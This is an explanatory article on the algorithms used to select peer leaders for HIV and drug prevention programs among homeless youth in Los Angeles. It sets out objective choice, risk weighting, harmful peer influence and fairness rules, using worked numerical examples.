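# Algorithms that choose peer leaders in youth health programs: what field deployments show about setting objectives

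## Peer-led health programs and the problem of choosing whom to train

Peer-led health programs train a few members of a community to pass health messages on to people they already know. Starting in 2016, researchers at the University of Southern California worked with centers for young people experiencing homelessness in Los Angeles on such a program for HIV prevention, and used algorithms to choose which young people to train. The algorithms address what computer scientists call influence maximization, the problem of choosing a fixed number of people in a social network so that information starting with them reaches as many others as possible. The algorithms' objective, meaning the quantity they are designed to maximize, was the expected number of young people who hear the message, while the program's purpose was to prevent HIV infections.

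### Why peers, and why so few of them

About 4.2 million adolescents and young adults experience homelessness in the United States each year, and estimates of HIV prevalence among them range from 3 to 11.5 percent, according to *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020). Yadav's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2018), which covers the first Los Angeles deployments, attributes part of the risk to unprotected sex and shared needles. *HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (Santa Maria, Businelle and colleagues, 2026) adds structural and psychosocial causes.

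The programs ran in drop-in centers, where young people can get food, clothing and case management without living on site. These centers serve a wider mix of youth than emergency shelters do, including those who sleep outdoors, stay in shelters or move between friends' couches. Staff can find young people there but may not be able to persuade them. Yadav notes that many have little access to health care and distrust adults. Their friends already influence their behavior, both toward risk and away from it. *Optimal characteristics of peer navigators*, a study of street-involved youth in Canada and Kenya, makes a similar case for peers, who share the identities and life experiences of the people they are trying to help.

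Training peer leaders takes considerable staff time. In the program Rice and colleagues describe, two or three facilitators spent about four hours with a group of up to five young people. They covered sexual health, HIV prevention, communication, leadership and self-care, mostly through games, role-play and discussion. Over the next seven weeks, facilitators held short check-ins to help the leaders plan conversations and work through ones that had gone badly. Leaders received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in. Their job was to talk to people they knew, especially others at the same center, and encourage regular HIV testing and condom use.

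No center could train everyone. *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2018) reports that programs usually train 15 to 20 percent of the youth at a center, in sessions of four to six. Yadav puts the manageable group size at three or four, because emotional and behavioral problems make larger groups hard to run. A center with 60 young people in its program might therefore train 12, in three sessions of four. The other 48 would hear the message directly from a peer leader, through someone a peer leader had told, or not at all.

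### How selection became the question

The popular opinion leader model is an established way for health programs to choose whom to train. The psychologist Jeffrey Kelly and colleagues developed it in the United States. Staff observe a community, identify its most popular and trusted members, and train them to bring up safer behavior in everyday conversation. The model's core elements include a target of training 15 percent of the population, according to *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*, which adapts the model to youth sports.

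Early peer-led programs had good results. *Social Network Interventions for HIV Transmission Elimination* (Pagkas-Bather, Young and colleagues, 2020) reviews a program for men who went to gay bars in four US states, where condomless sex declined. It also reviews one for Black men who have sex with men in three southern cities, where there was still less condomless anal sex after 8 and 12 months.

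The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) backed a far larger test. *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010) describes the study, which ran from 2002 to 2007 in five countries, with 20 to 40 venues in each. The researchers matched venues in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the opinion-leader program and the other to AIDS education. The venues were trade school dormitories in Russia, wine shops in India, markets in China, barrios in Peru and villages in Zimbabwe. In all, 18,147 people took part, according to aidsmap's news report *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*.

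Risky behavior fell by about 33 percent both in the venues with opinion leaders and in the comparison venues, and the two groups had comparable rates of new infections. Everyone in the study received condoms, repeated testing, treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, counseling and long interviews about their own sexual behavior. The investigators suspected that these services may have achieved most of what opinion leaders could have. If so, the trial shows that opinion leaders added little to intensive services, but it doesn't show what they achieve where such services do not exist. Pagkas-Bather and colleagues credit the program with the 33 percent fall, mostly among people at the highest risk, but this is hard to justify when the comparison venues improved just as much.

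Schneider, Zhou and Laumann (2015), in *A new HIV prevention network approach*, argued that the person who carries a message can matter more than the message, and that programs were choosing these people by inconsistent methods based on personal traits. They proposed choosing them by their position in the social network instead. Among men who have sex with men in southern India, they found that "bridges," people who connect groups that otherwise have little contact, were more likely to be innovators than men at the center of the network, men at its edge, or existing peer educators. One possible reason is that popular people face more pressure to conform, because their standing depends on the group's approval and they could lose it by promoting something new.

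Rice and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to expect that better selection could improve peer programs that had disappointed. The NIMH trial does not directly support that expectation, since it never compared ways of picking leaders. But a program could change how it picked leaders without hiring more staff. Popularity may also be a poor guide because popular people often know each other. *Testing a Social Network Intervention Using Vlogs to Promote Physical Activity* points out that in school classes, the students whom classmates name most often tend to cluster together in the network, which limits how far they can spread a message.

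### The problem in mathematical form

A social network, in the mathematical sense, is a set of people V and a set of ties E between pairs of them. The papers call the people "nodes" and the ties "edges." A person's degree is their number of ties. Degree-based selection chooses the people with the highest degree for training, and is the usual public-health method once someone has recorded a network.

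An algorithm also needs a model of how information spreads, so that it can compare groups of leaders before anyone is trained. The Los Angeles work built on the independent cascade model, which *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) describes step by step. At the start, only the peer leaders have the message. In the next time step, each leader tries to pass it to each neighbor in the network, and each attempt succeeds with a propagation probability p, independently of the others. Anyone who has just heard the message then gets one chance to pass it to each neighbor who has not. The process stops after a step in which nobody new hears the message.

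The algorithms in the field used a variant in which, as Wilder and colleagues explain, an informed person keeps trying to inform a neighbor at every time step until the neighbor has heard or time runs out. If p = 0.5 for a tie, the message gets through with probability 0.5 after one attempt and 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, after up to three.

Write S for the set of people the program trains, k for the number of places, and f(S) for the expected number of people who have the message at the end. The problem is then:

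maximize f(S) over all sets S ⊆ V with at most k people.

In this formula, f(S) includes the peer leaders, but field studies usually report reach, the number or share of other youth who receive the message. When every candidate group has the same number of leaders, the group with the highest f(S) also has the highest expected reach.

### A small example

This example has eight young people, A to H, two training places, p = 0.5 and one attempt per tie. A and B are each friends with C, D and E. F is friends with G and H, and these three have no ties to the other five. Degree-based selection trains A and B because each has degree 3 and nobody else has a degree above 2.

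C, D and E now each have two chances to hear the message, and each misses it only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.25. F, G and H never hear it, so the expected number informed is 2 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25.

Suppose the program trains A and F instead. F has the message, and G and H each hear it with probability 0.5, so the expected total on F's side is 2. On A's side, C, D and E each hear directly from A with probability 0.5. The message can reach B through any of these three friends, and each route works with probability 0.25, so B hears with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. B can then tell a friend whom A failed to reach. For any one friend, B hears through the other two with probability 0.44 and passes the message on half the time, which raises that friend's chance of hearing from 0.5 to about 0.61. The expected total on A's side, including A, is 1 + 0.58 + 3 × 0.61,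 or 3.41, which brings the total for both sides to 5.41.

| Leaders | Expected number informed | Of whom not leaders |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (highest degree) | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| A and F | 5.41 | 3.41 |

F is a better second choice than B, even though F has fewer friends, because A has already covered B's friends. More attempts per tie would not help A and B much, because together they can inform at most five people, while A and F could in principle inform all eight.

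The result depends on who the friends are. If B's three friends had been F, G and H, and those three had no other ties, A and B would have been the best pair, and selecting by number of friends would have chosen them. To tell whether degree-based selection would waste training places in its own network, a center therefore needs to know who is friends with whom, not only how many friends each young person has.

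### Diminishing returns and the greedy method

Training B alone would lead to 3.41 informed people, the same number as training A alone. If A is already trained, adding B raises the total from 3.41 to 4.25, a gain of only 0.84. Mathematicians call this pattern submodularity, which means that the gain from adding a person to a set of leaders never grows, and often shrinks, as the set gets larger.

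Diminishing returns hold for every network under the independent cascade model. If we flip the coin for every tie in advance and keep only the ties that would carry the message, the people informed are those connected to some leader by a path of the remaining ties. A new leader adds only the people whom earlier leaders do not already reach, and adding to the earlier leaders can never increase that number. Since this is true for every outcome of the coin flips, it is also true of the average number informed, f(S).

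Diminishing returns matter because checking every possible group is impractical. The example has only 28 possible pairs. *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) describes the first Los Angeles pilot with an algorithm, which had 62 young people and 11 leaders. There are about 500 billion ways to choose 11 people from 62. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time.

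The greedy method builds the group one person at a time. It estimates f for each candidate, usually by averaging many simulations of the spread, and picks the person who adds the most. It then repeats the comparison, given the people already chosen, until every place is filled. In the example, A and B tie for the first pick. If the method picks A, the remaining gains are 2 for F, 1.75 for G or H, 0.84 for B, and about 0.6 for C, D or E. It then picks F, which in this case gives the best possible pair.

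The greedy method does not always find the best group, but Kempe and colleagues, who set out the problem in this form in 2003, proved that its group achieves at least (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value of f, or roughly 63 percent, where e is about 2.718. Suppose the best group of k people would inform f* people in expectation, and call the difference between f* and the current greedy group's value the gap. Adding the whole best group to the current one would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from adding each of its k members alone sum to at least the gap, so at least one member would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks the person with the largest gain and therefore closes at least that much. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times f*, which is less than f*/e.

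All of this applies to f as the model defines it, for the network and propagation probability entered. If half the real friendships are missing from the data, a group that scores well on f may do poorly at the center. Yadav showed that the usual proof fails when some ties are uncertain and staff learn about them between training sessions, as was the case in the Los Angeles programs.

### The deployments

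The researchers tested three algorithms in the field. HEALER plans each training session to account for uncertainty about friendships, DOSIM is designed for cases where the propagation probability is unknown, and CHANGE requires interviewing only a fraction of the youth about their friendships. HEALER and DOSIM were each piloted in 2016, alongside a third pilot that used degree-based selection. The three pilots enrolled 173 young people at two service providers. Wilder and colleagues later piloted CHANGE with 64 youth, after a separate study with 72 others that tested only the collection of network data. The Los Angeles trial, the largest comparison, compared CHANGE with degree-based selection and with a group that received the centers' usual services.

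The rows below may count some young people twice, because the trial's first degree-based group and the 2016 degree-based pilot took place in the same city at around the same time and were almost the same size (54 and 55 members).

| Year | Site | Number of youth | Selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Drop-in center, Los Angeles | 62 | HEALER |
| 2016 | Drop-in center, Los Angeles | 56 | DOSIM |
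| 2016 | Drop-in center, Los Angeles (same as HEALER) | 55 | Degree-based selection |
| Published 2018 | Drop-in center, large US city | 64 | CHANGE |
| 2016 to 2018 | Three drop-in centers, Los Angeles | 713, in nine networks | CHANGE, degree-based selection, or observation only |

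## Deciding what the program should maximize

HEALER, DOSIM and CHANGE all choose peer leaders to maximize the expected number of young people who hear about HIV prevention, counting each person equally. *Thesis Proposal* (Wilder, 2018) defines DOSIM's goal as the greatest expected spread of information before a deadline. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) defines CHANGE's goal as the greatest expected number of youth who receive the information. Because the propagation probability was unknown, DOSIM and CHANGE both compare the expected number reached with the best that any group of leaders could achieve at each possible probability.

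The programs were also meant to prevent HIV infections, so peer leaders encouraged condom use and regular HIV testing. Yadav judged the 2016 pilots by how many youth went for HIV tests as well as by how far information spread. The outcomes compared in the Los Angeles trial were the share of youth who had had anal sex without a condom in the previous month and the share who had had vaginal sex without one. The algorithms did not include testing or condom use in their calculations.

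### From hearing a message to avoiding an infection

A message prevents an infection if a young person hears it, learns from it, changes their behavior, and would otherwise have acquired HIV. Suppose the program trains a group of leaders S. Let h_i be the chance that person i then hears the message, c_i the chance that hearing it changes their behavior, and r_i the amount by which that change lowers their chance of infection. Leaving aside infections that people pass on to others:

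expected infections prevented = the sum of h_i × c_i × r_i over everyone in the network.

The algorithms maximize only reach, the sum of h_i. If c_i × r_i is the same for everyone, the group of leaders with the greatest reach also prevents the most infections, because multiplying every group's total by the same number doesn't change their ranking. Reach is a poor guide when the message does much more for some people than for others. If c_i or r_i is close to zero for everyone, even the best possible leaders will prevent almost no infections.

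Some young people already know that condoms prevent HIV, so telling them again adds to reach but not to knowledge. A message can also become garbled as it passes between friends, and the independent cascade model treats garbled and accurate messages the same.

People may not act on what they learn. Blueprints' *Project Towards No Drug Abuse*, a review of the evidence on a high school drug-prevention course, includes a trial in 24 California schools in which researchers also asked students about sex. Right after the course, students had changed their beliefs about how common sex without condoms was among people their age. But none of the five measures of their own sexual intentions had changed, and a year later the course had made no difference to risky sexual behavior. The course was mainly about drugs, so this is weak evidence about HIV programs.

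Young people experiencing homelessness face further obstacles. *Network Approaches to Substance Use and HIV/Hepatitis C Risk among Homeless Youth* (Dombrowski, Sittner and colleagues, 2016) reviews research that links dependence on peers among highly mobile youth with survival sex (trading sex for necessities such as food or shelter). Someone who needs a place to sleep that night may know about condoms but be unable to insist on using one.

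The last link, from behavior to infection, depends on whether a person's partners have HIV and is the hardest to observe. If 1 percent of youth acquired HIV each year, there would be about two new infections in three months in a study of 713 people, far too few to compare three groups. This is a good reason to measure condom use instead, although the trial's yes-or-no questions would not detect improvement in a person who went from ten occasions without a condom to one.

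Wilder and colleagues list how the spread of information relates to changes in behavior as a subject for future research. The trial therefore tested all the links from hearing the message to changing behavior at once, but its algorithm modeled only the first link.

### Who counts, and for how much

The eight-person example from the previous section shows how unequal risk can change the choice of leaders. A and B are each friends with C, D and E, while F is friends with G and H. With two training places and p = 0.5, training A and F informs the most people. Now suppose C, D and E are five times as likely as the others to acquire HIV, and that hearing the message lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. Reaching one of these three prevents as many infections as reaching five of the others, so C, D and E each get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets a weight of 1.

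| Leaders | Expected number informed | Weighted by risk, leaders left out | Weighted by risk, leaders included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 5.41 | 10.72 | 12.72 |
| A and B | 4.25 | 11.25 | 13.25 |
| C and D | 4.20 | 4.64 | 14.64 |

If the program counts every youth equally, it should train A and F. If it weights youth by risk and counts only those whom leaders reach, it should train A and B, the pair that degree-based selection would have chosen. C, D and E each hear the message with probability 0.75 when both A and B are leaders, compared with 0.61 when A is the only leader they know. With risk weighting, that difference is worth more than reaching G and H. The best choice changes from A and F to A and B once C, D and E have about 3.7 times the risk of the others.

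As the last column shows, including the leaders can change which pair comes first when people have different weights, though it never does in a head count. If four hours of training protects a leader at least as well as hearing the message from a friend, the program should train two of the three youth at highest risk, even though they'd reach fewer people. Staff would have to decide whether the training is mainly meant to help the leaders themselves or the people they reach.

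The right weight for each person is c_i × r_i, the amount by which the message would lower their risk, rather than their risk alone. A young person who depends on survival sex may have a very high risk that advice from a friend does little to reduce, while someone with a moderate risk may be ready to change. Similarly, a person who took an HIV test last week gains little from a reminder this week but may need one in six months, since the program promotes regular testing. A sensible objective would give this person a smaller weight for the testing message and full weight for the message about condoms.

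Before the program began, the trial collected some of the data that risk weights would need by asking every participant about sexual behavior and HIV knowledge. But the researchers promised anonymity so that people would answer honestly, and using the answers to choose leaders would require linking them to names. Some youth might then report less risk than they face, and the algorithm would give them too little weight. Risk weights would also shift benefits from some groups of young people to others, which raises questions of fairness as well as health.

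In other work, Wilder did make reducing disease the objective. An algorithm for tuberculosis programs in India directs outreach to the parts of the population where it will most reduce overall disease rates. In simulation, it prevented more than 8,000 additional cases a year compared with existing policy. An equivalent for HIV among homeless youth would need a model of who has sex or shares needles with whom, and that network may differ considerably from the friendships through which youth spread the program's message.

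In *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose the people who start the spread to maximize the total benefit to everyone in the network, a more general objective than reach. In their example, one group of starters reaches three people who each gain 0.1, and another reaches two people who each gain 1. The second group reaches fewer people but produces a larger total benefit, 2 compared with 0.3. Their model also lets a person gain or lose depending on how many of their contacts have the message, with each additional contact mattering no more than the one before.

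That last assumption may not suit condom use. Some people might ignore one friend's advice but act when a second friend repeats it. In the eight-person example, training A and B gives C, D and E two trained friends each, while training A and F gives nobody more than one. If people need to hear from two leaders, training A and B could change more behavior despite reaching fewer people. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of threshold response needs a richer model.

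To learn how people respond, their method also needs recorded outcomes from many runs on the same network. A drop-in center could not supply these, because one run takes months and most of its clients leave within about six months. Cao and colleagues tested the method on the structure of real networks but with simulated outcomes, and it produced the highest average benefit of the methods they compared.

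### When people hear, and what it costs the leaders

Turnover at the centers also makes timing part of the objective. DOSIM's model runs for a fixed number of time steps, called the time horizon, and counts everyone who has the message at the end. Someone who hears it in the first step counts the same as someone who hears it in the last, and anyone who would have heard it one step later is not counted.

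The length of the horizon can change which leaders are best. Suppose that in the eight-person example H never came to the center, so F has only one friend. After a single time step, A and B are the better choice because they have informed 4.25 people on average, counting themselves, compared with 4 for A and F. But if informed people keep trying at every step, A and F are better over a long horizon because they will eventually inform all seven youth, while A and B can never inform more than five. More generally, short horizons favor people with many friends, since there is no time for the message to travel further.

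A program could instead add up the weeks each person has the message before the program ends. Suppose one group of leaders would reach 20 people by week 2 of a 12-week program and another would reach 24 people by week 10. The second group would reach more people, but the first group's 20 people would each have 10 weeks to act on the message, for a total of 200 weeks, compared with 48 for the second group.

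In the Los Angeles trial, leaders had three months to spread the message. The CHANGE group showed most of its improvement in condom use by the one-month survey, while the degree-based group took until the third month. Wilder and colleagues argue that faster change matters because it starts to limit transmission right away and because many youth leave the center within three months. These are good reasons to include speed in the objective, although the trial's result does not show that CHANGE was designed to be fast.

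The algorithms account for the burden on peer leaders only by limiting their number to k, which treats the role as equally demanding for everyone. In practice, it is harder for some young people than for others. Leaders in the trial most often came to five of the seven check-ins, which earned them $160 in all, including the payment for training. That money pays for the sessions but not for the conversations, and a leader with a dozen friends at the center has more of those than a leader with three. The conversations may also be harder for someone who is in crisis. But Wilder and colleagues see the role as a way for young people to make a difference in their community, so for some it may be a benefit. A program could ask each candidate how much of a burden the role would be and subtract that from their expected contribution. It could also leave the question to staff and to the young people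 themselves, who can turn down an invitation.

### When influence does harm

All of these changes keep influence maximization's assumption that more contact can only help. Under the independent cascade model, adding a leader or a friendship never lowers the expected number of people informed. This assumption can fail for behavior, because friends can encourage risky behavior as well as discourage it.

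Valente, Ritt-Olson and colleagues (2007), in *Peer Acceleration*, found evidence of such harm in a drug-prevention trial. They compared two versions of Project Towards No Drug Abuse (TND), the course that Blueprints reviews. Instructors led the standard version. TND Network covered similar content, but students led activities and learned mainly from each other. The researchers randomly assigned 75 classes in 14 alternative high schools in southern California: 25 to TND Network, 22 to the standard course and 28 to neither. Students named their friends from a class list, so the researchers could calculate how much each student's friends used tobacco, alcohol, marijuana and cocaine.

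A year later, TND Network had reduced drug use on average, while the standard course had made no detectable difference. But TND Network mainly helped students whose friends did not use drugs, and participants whose classroom friends did were more likely to increase their own use. In the other two groups, according to Blueprints, friends' drug use had no such effect on a combined measure of all four substances. Students in TND Network were also more likely to quit than those who received neither course, but this advantage shrank as their friends' drug use rose.

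Random assignment makes it hard to attribute this pattern to the kind of student who has friends who use drugs, since all three groups included such students. The size of the harm is much less certain, because the final analysis covered 541 of the 938 students who completed the first survey, and friends' drug use was somewhat lower in the TND Network classes at the start.

Peer-led programs reduce drug use on average. MacArthur, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Peer‐led interventions to prevent tobacco, alcohol and/or drug use among young people*, combined randomized trials and found that peer-led programs lowered the odds of smoking by 22 percent, drinking by 20 percent and cannabis use by 30 percent. Most of the trials were small and of low quality. Such an average can also include people whom a program harms, as it did in TND Network. Researchers in the United Kingdom who adapted a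 successful peer-led smoking program to illicit drugs cited that harm as one reason to develop the adaptation with more care (*Development of a framework for the co-production and prototyping*).

An HIV program that asks leaders to pass on specific advice may pose less of this risk than one that puts students together for hours of discussion. But homeless youth influence each other in harmful ways. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a study of 249 commercially sexually exploited young people in New York, in which 46 percent of girls, 44 percent of boys and 68 percent of transgender youth reported that friends had recruited them. They also cite research showing that homeless adolescents' networks shift over time toward peers who increase their HIV risk. Some of the relationships a program uses to spread prevention advice may therefore expose youth to the pressures it is trying to counter.

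An, Estrada and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence directly in *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks*, using 1990s survey data on 1,998 US high school students. They assumed that each student's smoking and marijuana use moves toward the average among their friends and classmates. They then scored each student by how much a change in that student's behavior would alter everyone else's, including effects that pass through several people. Friends had about twice as much influence on marijuana use as on smoking. A program could use these scores to choose whom to work with first, but none has yet tested this. The highest-scoring students could also do the most damage if their own use increased.

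### Forming groups that change friendships

*Social Network Based Substance Abuse Prevention via Network Modification (A Preliminary Study)* (Rahmattalabi, Barman Adhikari and colleagues, 2019) uses an objective that accounts for possible harm. Its algorithm, GUIDE, divides homeless youth into small groups for a six-week program to prevent hard-drug use. GUIDE maximizes the expected number of participants who are not using drugs one month after the program ends. Because this number can fall below its starting level, GUIDE can also identify when it would be better not to run the program.

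Before the program, each participant reports whether they use hard drugs, whom they know, and which of those ties are strong. The model then assumes that the groups change these ties:

| Pair of participants | In the same group | In different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two users | They form a strong tie | A strong tie stays strong, a weak one breaks |
| Two non-users | They form a strong tie | Existing ties stay as they were |
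| One user and one non-user | A strong tie stays strong, otherwise they form a weak one | A strong tie becomes weak, a weak one breaks |

The group's facilitator acts as one more non-user, with a strong tie to each non-user and a weak tie to each user. In the researchers' simulations, a strong tie has three times the influence of a weak one. A non-user's chance of starting to use drugs equals the share of influence on them that comes from users. A user's chance of stopping is 0.8 times the share that comes from non-users.

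Suppose eight young people, two of them users, have no ties to one another before the program. If staff divide them into two groups of four with one user in each, all the influence on each user comes from non-users, so each user's chance of stopping is 0.8. Each non-user has two strong ties to other non-users, one strong tie to the facilitator and a weak tie to the user. The user supplies a tenth of the influence on each non-user, so each non-user's chance of starting is 0.1. Across both groups, the expected number of non-users rises from 6 to 7.

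If both users are in the same group, they form a strong tie. Half the influence on each now comes from the other, and each one's chance of stopping falls to 0.4. The two non-users in that group each have a 0.25 chance of starting. Nothing changes in the other group, where nobody uses drugs. The expected number of non-users rises only to 6.3.

With more people and existing friendships, there are too many possible groupings to check by hand, and the problem is NP-hard. GUIDE starts from a random grouping, picks two groups, finds the best way to redivide their members, and repeats. It does this from 50 starting points and keeps the best result. The method is fast enough to form new groups when someone doesn't show up or refuses an assignment.

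Rahmattalabi and colleagues used simulations to compare GUIDE with three common methods, which assign people at random, let them join their friends, or spread users evenly across groups. The simulations ran on networks recorded among homeless youth at a Los Angeles drop-in center. In samples of 20 and 30 people, where 68 percent were users, the common methods left fewer non-users than at the start. GUIDE's groups always increased the number of non-users, though sometimes only slightly. Spreading users evenly did relatively well among the common methods, as the researchers' social work partners had expected.

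These results depend heavily on the assumed rules. The researchers set the strength of ties and the chances of switching using expert advice rather than measurements of real groups. A user who joins three non-users and a facilitator probably does not have an 80 percent chance of giving up hard drugs within weeks. GUIDE would score well on this test even if the rules were wrong, because the researchers evaluated its groups in simulations that used the same rules it used to form them.

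In 2019 Rahmattalabi and colleagues were preparing to use GUIDE with Urban Peak, a Denver organization that serves homeless youth. There is no published report that anyone did so. The project's web page, the University of Denver's *GUIDE*, still describes a program that the project "intends to develop."

GUIDE's objective also has gaps. USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Optimize Influence and Minimize Deviancy Training* warns that people who lose friends because of the program may form new ties and continue to spread drug use, and that dealers may resist the program. Most homeless youth lack conventional support, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, and ties to peers can help them use shelters. If a non-user drifts away from a friend who uses drugs, GUIDE's model counts only the lower chance that the non-user will start, even if that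 friend helped them find somewhere safe to sleep.

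## Sharing the benefit between groups of young people

Counting every young person equally does not guarantee equal benefit across groups, such as those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Suppose a center has 100 young people in its program, 80 in one group and 20 in another, and can train 10 of them as peer leaders. Plan A informs 40 people in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one, counting the leaders themselves. Plan B gives some of the places to youth with more friends in the smaller group, and informs 32 people in the larger group and 7 in the smaller one.

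An algorithm that maximizes the total number of people informed would choose plan A, which informs 42, over plan B, which informs 39. But plan A informs 50 percent of the larger group and only 10 percent of the smaller one, while plan B informs 40 percent and 35 percent. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (Tsang, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to define fairness for this problem. Bryan Wilder, Eric Rice and Milind Tambe, who co-wrote it, also worked on the Los Angeles trial.

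### Why the total can leave a group out

Rice and colleagues describe how the algorithm in the Los Angeles trial used a list of who had named whom as a friend at the center. It did not use race or gender. But people tend to befriend others like themselves, so a friendship network often contains clusters that roughly match racial or gender groups. An algorithm that chooses leaders from some clusters and not others will then favor some groups over others.

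Small groups are at a disadvantage because a leader in a small cluster soon runs out of people to inform. The greedy method chooses leaders from the larger group as long as each one adds more people than the first leader in the smaller group would, so the training places may run out before the smaller group gets a leader. In the example, switching from plan A to plan B informs 5 more people in the smaller group but 8 fewer in the larger one, so the total falls by 3.

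A poorly connected group can miss out whatever its size. In *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020) simulated a network with a well-connected core of 50 people and a periphery of 150. Any two core members were friends with probability 0.5, and any other two people with probability 0.1, so core members had about 40 friends on average and people in the periphery about 20. The simulation used five leaders, and each person who heard the message had a 0.05 probability of passing it to any given friend. A standard algorithm chose most of the leaders from the core. Core members then had an average probability above 0.25 of hearing the message, compared with about 0.05 for people in the larger periphery.

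Degree-based selection does not solve the problem. Yadav notes that it picks leaders from one area of the network and ignores the others.

### Rules for a fairer choice

Group c has N_c people, and u_c is the expected share of them who have the message at the end. The usual objective is the expected number of people with the message across all groups, the sum of N_c × u_c.

The simplest alternative is maximin, which makes the lowest share as high as possible:

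maximize the smallest u_c over all groups c.

If several plans tie, maximin selects the one with the highest total. In the example, the lowest share is 0.10 under plan A and 0.35 under plan B, so maximin selects B. Tsang and colleagues relate maximin to the legal concept of disparate impact, which roughly holds that a policy is unfair to a group if the group's success rate is much lower than other groups'.

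Maximin can greatly reduce the total number of people informed when one group is hard to reach. Tsang and colleagues prove that this reduction has no upper limit, using a network like the following. One young person has 100 friends. Another has a single friend, who knows nobody else. The program has one training place, and p = 0.1. Training the popular person informs 11 people on average. But if the person with one friend counts as a separate group, maximin gives the place to that person's friend, and the expected total falls to 1.1.

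Tsang and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, the diversity constraint. It guarantees each group at least what it could achieve by taking its proportional share of the leaders and going its own way. With k leaders and N people in total, group c's share is k_c = k × N_c / N, rounded up. Let M_c be the largest expected number of its own members that the group could inform with k_c leaders if it had no ties to anyone else. The rule is then:

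maximize the sum of N_c × u_c, provided that N_c × u_c ≥ M_c for every group c.

In the example, the larger group's share is 8 leaders and the smaller group's is 2. Suppose that, on their own, 8 leaders could inform 30 people in the larger group and 2 leaders could inform 5 in the smaller one. Plan A breaks the rule because it informs only 2 people in the smaller group, while plan B meets both minimums.

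The result changes if the 20 young people in the smaller group are not friends with each other. Two leaders could then inform only themselves, so the group's minimum would be 2, and the algorithm would choose plan A because it meets both minimums and has the higher total. The diversity constraint therefore protects groups with the fewest internal friendships the least. This keeps a program from using many leader places on people it can hardly reach, but a group can also receive less of the benefit because its members are new to the center or because the survey missed more of their friendships.

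Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, take an approach from welfare economics. They replace the total with a function that gives more credit for informing people in groups where few have heard the message:

W = the sum of N_c × u_c^α / α, for α below 1 and not equal to 0

W = the sum of N_c × log(u_c), for α = 0.

The number α controls how much inequality matters. At α = 1, the first formula would give the total. For lower values, informing one more person in a group adds about u_c^(α − 1) to W, so that person counts for more when u_c is small. Under plan A, one more person in the smaller group counts 2.2 times as much as one in the larger group at α = 0.5, 5 times as much at α = 0, and 125 times as much at α = −2. As α falls further, the rule approaches leximin, a stricter version of maximin that raises the worst-off group as far as possible, then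 the second worst-off, and so on.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total informed | 42 | 39 | A |
| Welfare function, α = 0.5 | 125.8 | 124.9 | A |
| Welfare function, α = 0 | −101.5 | −94.3 | B |
| Welfare function, α = −2 | −1,160 | −332 | B |
| Maximin (lowest share) | 0.10 | 0.35 | B |
| Diversity constraint (minimums of 30 and 5) | Not met | Met | B |

Each rule has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. The preferred plan changes from A to B when α drops below about 0.4.

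The price of fairness is the share of the total that a program gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. Under plan B, the program informs 39 people instead of 42, so the price of fairness is about 7 percent. Tsang and colleagues express it as a ratio instead, here 42/39, or about 1.08.

### Problems with the rules

None of these rules requires the groups' shares to be equal. Some researchers have proposed such a requirement, called demographic parity, but it can leave both groups worse off. It would allow a plan that informed 8 people in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one, a tenth of each, but rule out Plan B, which informs about four times as many people and does better for both groups.

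Rahmattalabi and colleagues show that the diversity constraint can also rule out a plan that is both fairer and more effective. In their example, two groups of equal size have minimum shares of 25 and 55 percent, and the second minimum is higher because that group is better connected. The constraint rules out a plan that informs 50 percent of each group, because the second group falls below its minimum. It allows a plan that informs 30 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, although this plan informs fewer people overall and leaves a wider gap between the groups.

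Their own welfare function is also flawed, because it can favor a plan with a wider gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. In their example, a network has three groups of 100 people. One plan informs 30, 70 and 80 people in the three groups, and another informs 34, 60 and 86. Both inform 180 people in total, but the gap is 50 people under the first plan and 52 under the second. The welfare function scores the second plan higher at every value of α they checked, because that plan informs more people in the worst-off group. They prove that when groups have ties to each other, no welfare function that meets their other requirements can always avoid this problem, since moving a leader from one group to another may also change how many people hear the message in a third.

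Maximin is harder to optimize than the welfare function. The greedy method works on the welfare function because that function has diminishing returns, which maximin lacks. Suppose four people have no ties, two are in each group, and the program has trained one from each, so half of each group has the message. Training a third person leaves the lowest share at one half, but training the fourth then raises it to one. Because the greedy method evaluates only one addition at a time, training the third person shows no gain.

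Tsang and colleagues set a target for each group and search for leaders who meet all the targets at once. The search gradually puts more weight on the groups furthest from their targets. For maximin, the algorithm repeats the search to find the highest share it can secure for every group. Each group gets at least about 63 percent of its target, provided there are many more leaders than groups.

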